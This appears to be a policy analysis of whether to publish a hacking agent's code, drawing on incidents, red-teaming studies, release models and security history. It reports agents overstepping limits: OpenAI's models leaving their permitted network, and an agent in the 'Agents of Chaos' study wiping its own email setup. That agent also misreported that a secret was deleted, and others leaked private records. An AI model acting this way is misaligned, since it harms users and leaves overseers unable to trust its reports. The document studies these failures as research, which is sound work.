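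The victim's logs also yielded useful safety findings about an unreleased model that outsiders could not otherwise examine. Most of the agent's roughly 17,600 recovered actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, pointed out that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

Neither the attack nor the defense required a published hacking agent. The defenders needed a general model that would read attack records, and the models that attacked them were not public in the form OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face first guessed that the attacker was using either a tricked commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The incident is therefore good evidence for letting defenders have open weights, but almost no evidence for releasing the firm's code.

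### What researchers learned by breaking agents

The evidence on failure modes is more relevant to the firm's decision because it involves complete agents. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents for *Agents of Chaos* and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line and could rewrite their own instruction files.

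In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash asked for confirmation, then wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the account on the email provider's website.

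Another researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash handed over 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine messages. A different agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number in an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Other agents got stuck in loops that wasted computing power, accepted false claims about who owned them, or passed unsafe habits to each other. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get help with forging emails.

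The team counted at least ten significant security breaches. They did not try to estimate how often such failures happen, reasonably arguing that one concrete example is enough to prove a weakness exists. A company therefore can't use the study to work out how likely its own agent is to leak an email. The study also doesn't allow a fair comparison of models. Four agents ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but different people asked them to do different things.

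All six agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging services. The researchers found these failures by talking to the agents through chat and email, which did not require the code to be public. A company could have let them test a closed product the same way.

The researchers needed control over the whole set-up. They planted sensitive information in a mailbox, read the agents' memory files and checked the agents' reports against what had actually happened. When scheduled tasks kept failing, they upgraded OpenClaw in the middle of the study. They also published the full Discord conversations. A cooperative vendor could have offered all of this in a test environment, but it would have decided which researchers got access and might have objected to publishing the conversations. Because the software was public, the team didn't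 need permission. Open weights were less important, since two of the agents used a closed model and still produced useful results.

OpenClaw is a personal assistant, and most of what went wrong involved memory, identity and permissions, which a hacking agent also has to handle. Researchers can study these problems without anyone releasing a hacking agent. But they can learn less from a personal assistant about failures specific to hacking, such as an agent leaving the network it has permission to test. OpenAI's models did that in July. OpenAI has since brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, which shows that outsiders can study a withheld system if its holder agrees.

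### Reading attack code to build defences

Security companies study published attack agents. Elastic's *AI Security* analyses five of them, including ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. They act in bursts of two to 25 seconds, and none has code that confines it to systems the user has permission to attack. An analyst can properly establish that this restriction is missing only by reading the code, though anyone watching an attack could time the bursts. Elastic also offers a query that searches a company's logs for traces of these agents.

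Defenders can sometimes write a detection rule from victims' logs alone. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs an intrusion in which a CyberStrikeAI server spent 16 days in four Amazon cloud accounts, using eight identities. Six existing detection rules each caught only part of what it did. Elastic built two new ones from the cloud provider's record of the intrusion. This method would have worked equally well against an agent whose code was secret, but defenders can use it only after an attack has happened.

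Public code could let defenders prepare before there is a victim, but attackers may use it before defenders are ready. Google published its guide to defending against such frameworks on 30 October, two to three months after ARTEX appeared. A rule that depends on a program's default settings also stops working when someone changes them. Rules based on speed should last longer, because an attacker who slows the agent down gives up much of its advantage.

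None of these sources reports how many attacks detection rules derived from public code have stopped, which is the number the firm would most like to know. The firm could also get part of the benefit by giving its code only to a few companies that write such rules.

Security researchers have long published offensive tools, and some have explained why. Researchers at Endgame, a security company that joined Elastic in 2019, wrote *Why we release our security research* a week after OpenAI decided to withhold the full version of GPT-2. Endgame had released a program that learned to alter malicious files so that they would get past a machine-learning virus scanner. It had also released EMBER, a dataset with a working scanner of that type, which in effect gave attackers the design of a modern defence.

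The researchers' main reason for releasing the evasion program was that defenders can reduce a weakness more easily once they have seen it. They regarded the program as an early warning, because attackers at the time had much easier ways to get past a scanner. They also wanted others to be able to check the work, since a researcher can easily make a model look better than it is by fitting it too closely to its own data or selecting its best results.

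The researchers attached conditions. The evasion program attacked a model that resembled commercial scanners but did not copy one, and they published the best defence they knew alongside it. They recommended telling affected companies early (coordinated disclosure) and asking people with no stake in the publication to think through the worst cases. They also admitted that this approach has limits, because software makers can't patch people who believe a fake photograph or a fraudulent message. For models that their authors consider dangerous, they suggested a review and then a report that includes a way to reduce the harm. They thought a state could rebuild GPT-2, but that "every script kiddie on the internet" probably shouldn't have it.

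The conditions would be hard for the firm to meet. A researcher who publishes one technique can also publish its remedy, but a hacking agent tries whatever weaknesses it finds, so defending against it means repairing all of them quickly, which many organisations can't do. The Endgame argument works better for individual parts of the agent, such as a new attack method with a known fix, than for the complete agent.

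### The safety case for open models

EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3, argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) that some important safety research is possible only with a large trained model. The clearest example is interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal numbers produce its output and so requires access to those numbers. Some abilities worth studying also appear only in larger models, and EleutherAI wanted researchers without much money to be able to study them.

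EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first truly transformative AI would be a larger version of existing models. GPT-3 had been in use without causing a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of its size were not catastrophically dangerous and thought researchers should study them before dangerous ones arrived. EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3, because no one could know what such a system might do.

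EleutherAI also thought secrecy achieved very little. In its view, OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed that a simple design worked if it was large enough. Well-funded groups could then copy it, and the most dangerous people were probably among them.

*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published the training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, with a 90% confidence interval of one to six months, and Meta would have finished a larger model, OPT-175B, about two weeks sooner. A lack of suitable data and the code to process it delayed EleutherAI by roughly another four weeks. These are one person's judgements about events that didn't happen, but they suggest that withholding code causes a delay, mostly for groups with less experience and fewer people. Two months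 is a short delay, though it may be longer than EleutherAI's 99% figure would lead one to expect.

The interpretability argument is still a strong reason to publish the weights of some capable models, but it gives little reason to publish an agent's code. A scaffold has no learned weights to interpret, and a researcher who needs one can write it or download a harmless one. The argument from experience is also weaker for code. EleutherAI could cite GPT-3's record because GPT-3 itself was not going to get much bigger. A scaffold improves with each new model, so a harmless first year is only limited evidence that the second year will be harmless too.

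### Publishing the tests and keeping the agent

In 2023 ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, gave several agents 12 computer tasks, from a Wikipedia search to a phishing campaign. It wanted to know how close agents were to earning money, acquiring computing power, copying themselves and adapting to changes around them. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how an outside programmer wrote a new agent and repeated most of the tasks.

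The new agent combined GPT-4 with a command line and a web browser. It completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed and also created a Bitcoin wallet, although it did worse at setting up the language model GPT-J. The programmer ran it on a laptop instead of a cloud server, gave it no email address or debit card, and didn't attempt the last three tasks, expecting it to fail. Still, the programmer reproduced the main result with newly written code, so a good description was enough, at least for a simple agent.

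A reader pointed out that the results of this kind of reproduction depended heavily on the quality of the prompts, which the programmer had spent two or three hours writing, so a difference between two scores might have little to do with the models. A standard set of tests would fix that by letting everyone use the same instructions and practice tasks, with each task split into steps so that an agent stuck on one step could still attempt the next.

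The programmer had hesitated to publish the agent for fear of helping others build more capable ones. The reader advised against releasing any state-of-the-art agent but thought releasing the evaluation "would provide most of the benefits". AI companies could test their models with it, others could develop new tests from it, and researchers could use it to build agents that reject dangerous actions.

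Other readers disagreed. One wanted everything published because public claims about agents were already messy and misleading. Another raised the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each release something, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. The programmer suspected that better scaffolds speed up safety research and AI capabilities equally. A reader replied that this wasn't good enough, because safety research was behind and had to catch up. The programmer eventually released the agent as part of METR's collection of tasks. By then there was little to protect, because the code was simple and used only techniques already available online.

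ARC Evals had faced the same question about its own report. Its *Managing risks of our own work* explains that the group published to improve public understanding of dangerous capabilities and the methods for testing them. It also acknowledges that such research might make those capabilities easier to develop, and notes that the creator of Auto-GPT, an early public agent, said a description had inspired him.

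"Most of the benefits" seems about right for reproducing results, but too optimistic for other uses. A defender can test alarms on a published practice network, but still needs an agent to attack it. Tests are also worse at finding failures that no one has thought of. Shapira and colleagues let people talk freely to complete agents because they believed fixed benchmarks can't fully capture the risks from memory, outside messages and delegated authority. A benchmark also doesn't help a team like Hugging Face's, which needed a working model that night.

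Published tests also help people improve attack agents, and the answers can become a target, as they did at Hugging Face in July. The firm could reduce the second problem by publishing its practice machines and scoring rules but keeping the solutions private, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check that the scoring is fair. That still looks like a good compromise if the agent is clearly better than the public ones. It makes less difference for an ordinary agent, because researchers can run the tests with an agent already on GitHub.

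### Closing ordinary software

Some organisations have also hidden the code of harmless software because they feared that attackers would use AI to search it for flaws. In spring 2026, NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, and the appointment-scheduling software company Cal.com made previously public source code private.

It is reasonable to worry that publishing code helps attackers, because reading source code is often the quickest way to find a mistake in it, and a model can read far more code than a person can. If the code is closed, the owner can still have a model search all of it and fix the mistakes it finds, while an attacker has to probe the running service from outside.

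Official advice in Britain has long favoured openness. The government's Service Standard tells teams building public services to make new source code open and reusable, and to convincingly explain why they keep any part closed. Under that rule, a team could justify keeping one component closed until a specific flaw is fixed, but a general fear of AI would be a weak reason to close everything.

Closing a repository mainly protects code written afterwards, because copies of the earlier code survive. It also shuts out volunteers and researchers who might report flaws, and other public bodies that might reuse the software. EleutherAI dismissed restrictions on language models by citing an old rule of computer security, that "security through obscurity is not security". The rule fits software such as a hospital booking system better than it fits language models, because a serious flaw makes such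 a system unsafe whether or not its code is public.

The July attack gives the objectors some more support. OpenAI concluded from it that advanced models can find and exploit new routes into real systems "without source-code access". According to the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security, one of the first things the agent obtained from Hugging Face was the source code of the program it was attacking. So closed code may not stay secret for long once an attacker has found a way in. But the agent had enormous computing resources, and an attacker with fewer might have given up without the code.

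Neither closure is a good model for the firm. NHS England can repair a flaw in its own software, and knowing about the flaw is then of little use to anyone. If the firm publishes a hacking agent, it can't repair the flaws the agent exploits, because they are in other people's systems.

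## Working out who is delayed

A published hacking agent reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, so the firm needs to compare what each side would do with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. It covers only the effect on misuse, and leaves the other benefits of openness, such as faster science, to be weighed separately.

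How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. It also depends on whether attackers can use what they read, since some research is enough to cause harm by itself and some requires a large investment in other skills and equipment. Even defensive research can help them, because someone who knows how a detector works may find a way round it.

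Defenders may also know about a danger already, or lack the staff to act on a warning. But unlike attackers, they need a remedy and enough people to work on it, and the remedy has to reach everyone at risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new scientific idea helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones can write it themselves from the paper. Model weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model.

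### Why the rules for software flaws may not fit

When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, it called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University, who rebuilt GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

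Shevlane and Dafoe warned both sides against copying these norms. They argued that publishing a software flaw often improves security for reasons particular to software. The maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. Somebody else would probably have found the flaw anyway. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system.

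Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often resemble the locks more than the software. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detectors may not help much, since an attacker can test fakes against a detector and send only those that pass. They tentatively concluded that publication would damage security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it would in computer security.

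A hacking agent falls between the two, because system owners can patch most of the flaws it exploits but are slow to do so. *Security Stagflation*, by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), cites Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, in which the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. The time to resolve them fully rose from 32 days to 43.

The list of factors is a good checklist, but it doesn't indicate how much delay is worth having or who would bear it.

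### Three groups and four policies

Commey quantified two of the factors: how soon attackers would get the capability anyway, and how soon defenders can put a remedy in place. The calculation applies to a developer that already has a dual-use AI model and must decide what to do with the weights. It divides the people affected into three groups.

If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for another way to get a capable model. They may steal the weights, buy access to a hosted model through an intermediary, train an imitation on its answers or use a model released abroad. Opportunists attack mainly when it is easy, so their number grows with public access. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

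The developer has four options. Under controlled access, a form of structured access, it hosts the model and decides who may use it. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it later. The other two options are to release the weights immediately, either with safeguards such as trained-in refusals or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards but many opportunists won't.

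Under restriction, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. A group that has searched for a year without success has the same average wait ahead of it as one that has just started. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 a year for defenders, an average wait of 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its λ is the sum of their rates.

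At the baseline rates, adversaries get a substitute sooner on average, but defenders would still get one first about 42% of the time.

### Access over time

Commey's first formula measures how much access a group has over the whole future if the developer withholds the model, counting early access for more than late access:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate, 0.35 a year in the baseline, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. Someone who has the model from the start gets 1/ρ, or 2.86. Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90. So adversaries keep 73% of the access they would have under open release, and defenders keep 67%.

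Restriction makes the slower group lose more access, whatever the discount rate. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model gives adversaries an advantage they would not have had if everyone had received it at once. Commey calls this access inversion. This effect doesn't prove that release is better, because the comparison leaves out opportunists and an hour of access may do more harm in one group's hands than good in another's.

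### Capability added by a given date

A decision-maker may care more about a particular date, such as one year from now. The chance that a group has found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Release makes no difference to a group that already has a substitute, so the capability it adds is the usefulness of the model to that group, q, multiplied by the chance that the group would still be without one:

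Added capability = q × e^(−λt)

If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), the baseline rates give these results:

| Time after the decision | Added to sophisticated adversaries | Added to defenders | Added to opportunists with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1 |
| One year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 |

After a year, release has helped defenders somewhat more than the adversaries people usually worry about, but it has helped opportunists twice as much as defenders. In the opportunists' column, Commey assumes the limiting case, in which they would never have found a substitute, because they have few other routes.

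The order of the first two groups is easily reversed. Commey's own baseline assumes the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Release then adds 0.43 to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders at one year, but it adds more to adversaries at any date before about seven months. Commey also gives an example in which defenders get substitutes much faster than adversaries, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2. In that case, release adds 0.82 to adversaries at one year and only 0.22 to defenders, most of whom would already have a substitute.

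These amounts of capability still have to be converted into harm and protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit of capability prevents 10 units of damage when defenders have it, and causes 6 when sophisticated adversaries have it and 2 when opportunists do. After a year, release would prevent about 5.0 units of damage and cause about 4.3, so it would be worthwhile unless being unable to recall the weights did more than about 0.6 units of permanent harm. If opportunists caused 3 units instead of 2, the damage would rise to 5.3 and release would be a mistake. A small change in a number that nobody knows can therefore reverse the decision.

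If a state already has an equally good tool, withholding doesn't reduce what the state can do, so it is justified only if the opportunist attacks and permanent losses it prevents outweigh what defenders give up. In a simplified version where harm is proportional to capability, Commey shows that faster substitution by sophisticated adversaries always strengthens the case for release. Release may become better than control above some rate of substitution, but if opportunists would do enough damage, control remains better even when every sophisticated adversary gets a substitute immediately.

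### When a head start for defenders works

Early access is useful to defenders only if they finish protecting something before attackers catch up. Commey counts a window as successful if a typical recipient has protection in place before a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If recipients deploy protection at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

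P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders win the race if there is no deadline, and the rest of the formula adjusts for the deadline.

In the baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so a recipient takes about five months on average. A one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time and a six-month window about 60%. No window can succeed more than 72% of the time, because the adversary is sometimes faster than the recipient. Extending the window beyond a year would therefore barely raise the success rate, though it would still keep the weights from opportunists.

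A window does little good when defenders are slow and adversaries are fast, so its length is poor evidence that it protects anyone. If defenders take two years on average to deploy (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time.

The 70% describes one typical recipient, not the share of vulnerable computers that would be safe. Commey accounts for coverage separately, and in the baseline assumes the selected defenders have a little under half the reach of an open release. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a recipient leaks the model.

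Several sources suggest that deployment is the weak point for defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that defenders with few resources gain little from AI in the short term, because repairing their systems is still slow and laborious. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which favors giving defenders better access than attackers, acknowledges that defenders often adopt new tools too late. The public record for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes by November 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this record leaves out partners' repairs to their own software.

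### A more favorable estimate of the head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reached a more confident conclusion with a different calculation. It treats release as a game in which an AI company first chooses how long only defenders will have its new model. A defender and an attacker then race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, possibly by comparing the patched program with the old one, and write an exploit.

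Because the attacker has fewer steps, giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the far stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall position hardly improved. A head start for the defender brought the frequency back down to 0.27. The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation with randomly varied capabilities for four successive model upgrades, and a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade.

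However, the game's assumptions favor the head start. The attacker has to use the previous model until the window closes, nobody steals the new one, and no other company releases anything comparable. In reality, open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, so a substitute could well arrive before the 168 days are over.

The length of the window also depends on some convenient choices. Landolt and colleagues set the penalty for delay within the range where the best answer is neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait. The best window for Mythos Preview falls to 12 weeks if the game has one flaw instead of two. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the capabilities from benchmark results. The game supports the idea that a lead matters more to defenders than the general level of AI, but a company can't use it to decide how many days to wait.

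### How often each policy wins

Commey also compared all four policies in a fuller calculation that includes opportunist attacks, the ordinary benefits of access and the permanent downside of releasing weights. This version treats large capability gaps as disproportionately damaging. Commey first scored each policy with the baseline inputs, then varied thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy scored highest in each. The scores have no natural unit, and higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

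| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

A defender-first window of 1.72 years narrowly performs best in the baseline case. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed at most two years and the best length was close to that limit.

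The 43.6% in the last column is the share of input combinations in which open weights with safeguards came out best, not the probability that they are the right choice. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the mechanisms compete, rather than estimating them from data, and also chose the ranges over which they vary. Other ranges could give other shares, and nothing suggests that the real world is equally likely to be at any point in the ranges Commey used.

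Commey tested this by narrowing and widening the ranges. Controlled access won 7.7% of the combinations with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. The share won by minimally restricted weights rose from 0.5% to 10.6%. Open weights with safeguards always won the most combinations, but with the wide ranges their 33.4% was barely ahead of controlled access. The defender-first window won 642 combinations in the main scan, but 118 of those wins were by less than 0.01.

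The scan is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. Controlled access was the best option in only 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunist misuse, but in 38.2% of those in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% to 12.9% as sophisticated adversaries found substitutes faster, and from 31.5% to 6.5% as the general benefits of wider access grew. These benefits include privacy, competition and local control, and have little to do with who attacks whom. So two people who agree about every attacker could still disagree about release because they value openness differently.

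### Agent code instead of weights

If the firm uses Commey's calculation for an agent's code, it should usually give sophisticated adversaries a much higher rate of substitution. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* describes how a team built an open version of OpenAI's research agent in 24 hours. The copy may not work as well as the original, but it shows how quickly a team can build a substitute.

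Rewriting code that is already visible can be just as quick. Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code in March 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. According to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*, a developer used an AI tool to port it to Python, and the new version had tens of thousands of stars on GitHub within hours. That developer had the original to work from, so the episode is weak evidence of how long an outsider would need without it.

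Outsiders may not need a close copy. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product let its company's model complete longer tasks than METR's default scaffolds did, one of which simply takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. The scaffold had a larger effect on cost than on success, and one model used twice as much text per solved task in the simplest scaffold as in another.

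All of that evidence comes from general or programming tasks, and hacking may be different. Deng and colleagues compared their planning agent with older designs on 13 practice machines. Their agent took full control of 12, and the best older agent took full control of nine. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) found that an agent called ARTEMIS clearly outperformed Codex and another agent, even when all three ran on GPT-5. The other agents couldn't keep working for ten hours as ARTEMIS did, and they tended to lose track of the overall goal. A scaffold probably matters more in a long break-in than in a short repair, so the firm can't assume that an attacker will replace a good hacking agent in a day.

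For an ordinary agent, skilled groups might need two weeks on average to build an equivalent, small defenders might need six months, and opportunists might never manage it. After three months, release would have added almost nothing to the skilled groups' access, about 0.61 to the small defenders' and 1 to the opportunists'. Whether skilled attackers get the code hardly matters by then, and the decision depends on whether small defenders would prevent more damage with it than opportunists would cause. On Commey's measure, a defender-first window would succeed only about 9% of the time, even if it lasted forever. It could still be worthwhile, because that measure counts only sophisticated adversaries and the window would also delay opportunists.

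But packaged agents such as ARTEX may already give opportunists a substitute. Every group could also download ARTEX on the same day, so Commey's assumption that each group finds its substitute independently does not hold. Another agent like ARTEX would then be of little extra use to any group, including defenders, and the firm's decision would matter less than either side of the debate suggests.

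Shevlane and Dafoe would object to this last step. They accept that publishing something does less harm if attackers could rediscover it themselves, but they think researchers should ignore the possibility that another researcher will publish it anyway. They would ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Commey counts rival releases as another way to get a substitute.

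Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. The firm can't control its competitors, so to predict the consequences of its own release, it has to count what they have published. Someone writing a rule for all developers should not count this, because the rule would change what developers publish. If the two calculations give very different results, developers would have much to gain from agreeing on a common policy, although no agreement can undo a release that has already happened.

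Two other inputs change for code. Commey holds the usefulness of the released model fixed, but an agent becomes more useful as models improve, so the firm would need to try a range of values for q and should favour higher ones for later dates. The permanent harm from release may be lower while the agent works well only with a hosted model, because the model's provider can still cut attackers off.

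### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that the calculation needs and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to get from access to tested protection that is actually in place
- how many people would attack only because a public release made it easy, and how much harm they would do
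- how much extra protection comes from letting more people take part, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection
- how often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive records in-house.

The time an attacker waits for a capability can differ from the published lag between open and closed models. The attacker may get the capability earlier by stealing it, or later for lack of hardware. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who can download it can't run it.

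Some of these quantities would be easier to estimate for the firm's agent than for a leading AI model. The firm could give a few outside programmers a public description of the agent and time how long they take to build something equally good. It could also lend the agent to some clients and record how many days they take to repair what it finds. The number of new attackers is harder to estimate, because an experiment can measure how many novices succeed with the agent but not how many people would try.

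## What restriction achieved in computer security and cryptography

Nobody can yet say how many attackers a published hacking agent would create. But people have been deciding whether to publish attack code since at least 1988, and for some of those decisions there are records of who already had the code, how long secrecy lasted and what attackers did next.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that breaks into computers and copies itself from one to the next. It destroyed nothing, but the copies piled up until many machines could do no other work. According to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), the worm affected less than 5% of the machines on a network of over 60,000, for a few days at most.

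The worm travelled as a binary, which computers can run but people can hardly read. To find out what it did, programmers had to reconstruct its source code by decompiling it. A group at MIT finished about 35 hours after the release, and one at Berkeley four hours later. On 8 November about 50 people met officials of the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), and agreed not to give their decompiled copies to the public. They feared that the code, which used several little-known techniques, would give attackers a framework for another worm.

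The center also asked Purdue University to remove public access to its own worm files. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*, Purdue complied to be cooperative, although its researcher Eugene Spafford said nobody could have built a new worm from those files. He thought trying to control the information was "a losing battle".

A month later, by 8 December, Spafford knew of at least eleven decompiled versions (*The Internet Worm Program*, 1988). He was sure that at least ten times as many existed or were in progress, because the binary had spread so widely and many people had the skill to decompile it. The agreement can only have delayed people who couldn't decompile it themselves and didn't know anyone who could.

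No comparable worm hit the internet for years, but withholding the code probably had little to do with that. Berkeley published patches for the flaws within two days, and patched machines were safe from the worm no matter who had its code. Secrecy may have stopped someone from reusing the code that spread the worm to exploit new flaws, but there is no evidence either way.

The drawbacks of withholding the worm's code are easier to see. System administrators wanted to read the code to be sure they had closed every hole. During the outbreak, people at Berkeley and MIT knew that repairing the mail program alone would not keep the worm out, but nobody publicised this. Purdue found out more than 12 hours later, when its repaired machines were reinfected. Confusion caused this, but a policy of secrecy can have the same effect. Spafford later argued that limiting in-depth information doesn't stop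 a determined attacker and reduces the number of people able to help. He had taken a middle course himself, publishing a long description of the worm and its remedies but almost none of the source code.

### SATAN

In April 1995 two security researchers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network for known weaknesses and listed them in a web browser, but did not break in. *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) reports that the head of the Pentagon's computer-security team compared the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", a consultant compared it to giving out rocket launchers, and Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him over it. Farmer himself expected the program to cause some people serious damage.

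Because its authors published SATAN anyway, the predictions can be compared with what happened. Attackers already had substitutes. Before the release, the CERT Coordination Center, the emergency response team that the US government set up after the Morris worm, told administrators in an advisory that two free tools for finding similar weaknesses were already available to download. The hacker Kevin Mitnick had also stolen an early copy of SATAN from Farmer's computer.

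About two years later, Venema told the Dutch magazine Computable that the feared wave of break-ins had not come, and that response teams and police thought SATAN had done more good than harm. He had an interest in saying so, but *CERT(sm) Coordination Center Statistics* gives his account some support. The center received reports of 2,412 incidents in 1995, 3% more than in 1994, compared with a 75% increase the year before.

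These figures are too crude to show that SATAN was harmless. CERT explained that other response teams were now taking some of the reports, that many sites dealt with repeat incidents themselves, and that its own staff had become better at recognising when several reports described one large incident. It also counted an attack on hundreds of sites as a single incident. The CERT Coordination Center's *Widespread Attacks on Internet Sites* (1995) warned in December of intruders who had been active for several weeks, though it is not known whether they used SATAN. Many people also used SATAN to scan systems without permission, some only out of curiosity. The statistics make a catastrophe unlikely but don't rule out a moderate increase in break-ins.

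The evidence for the benefits is no better. Venema said the main purpose was to make people aware of old problems, all of which had known solutions. In autumn 1996, after a year and a half of publicity, Farmer surveyed the web servers of banks, newspapers, the US government and other organisations, and found that three-quarters still ran software with known holes.

SATAN also left the hard part of an attack to its user. In the same interview, Venema contrasted this with giving away a program that automates a difficult break-in, after which getting in suddenly takes no effort. That description fits a hacking agent. SATAN and ARTEX are both easy to notice, however. A comment in *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection kept by SATAN's developers, compares the traces it left in a machine's records to a rock concert, and ARTEX sets off alarms for much the same reason.

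### How the waiting period works

Before 1988, according to Computable's interview, Unix users treated security flaws as a taboo subject. After the 1988 worm, CERT began collecting reports of flaws and passing them to the software's makers, but it generally published nothing until there was a repair, so a maker could take as long as it liked. Some researchers lost patience and immediately published everything they found, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. This practice, known as full disclosure, embarrassed makers into acting but left their customers exposed in the meantime.

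Most of the industry now accepts coordinated disclosure as a compromise, usually with a fixed deadline. CERT's default is 45 days. Google's research team Project Zero gives 90 days, with another 30 if a patch exists but many users have not yet installed it.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out why a deadline can be better than both extremes in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In a simplified form of their model, a public body such as CERT chooses the day T on which it will publish, and the maker then chooses the day τ on which to deliver a patch. A fast patch costs more to make, so the cost C(τ) falls as τ rises. The users' losses L(τ, T) rise with every day they wait, and rise much faster once the flaw is public. Society wants the smallest total of the two:

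C(τ) + L(τ, T)

The maker feels only part of its customers' losses, through lost business and reputation. If that part is λ, which is less than 1, the maker instead minimises:

C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

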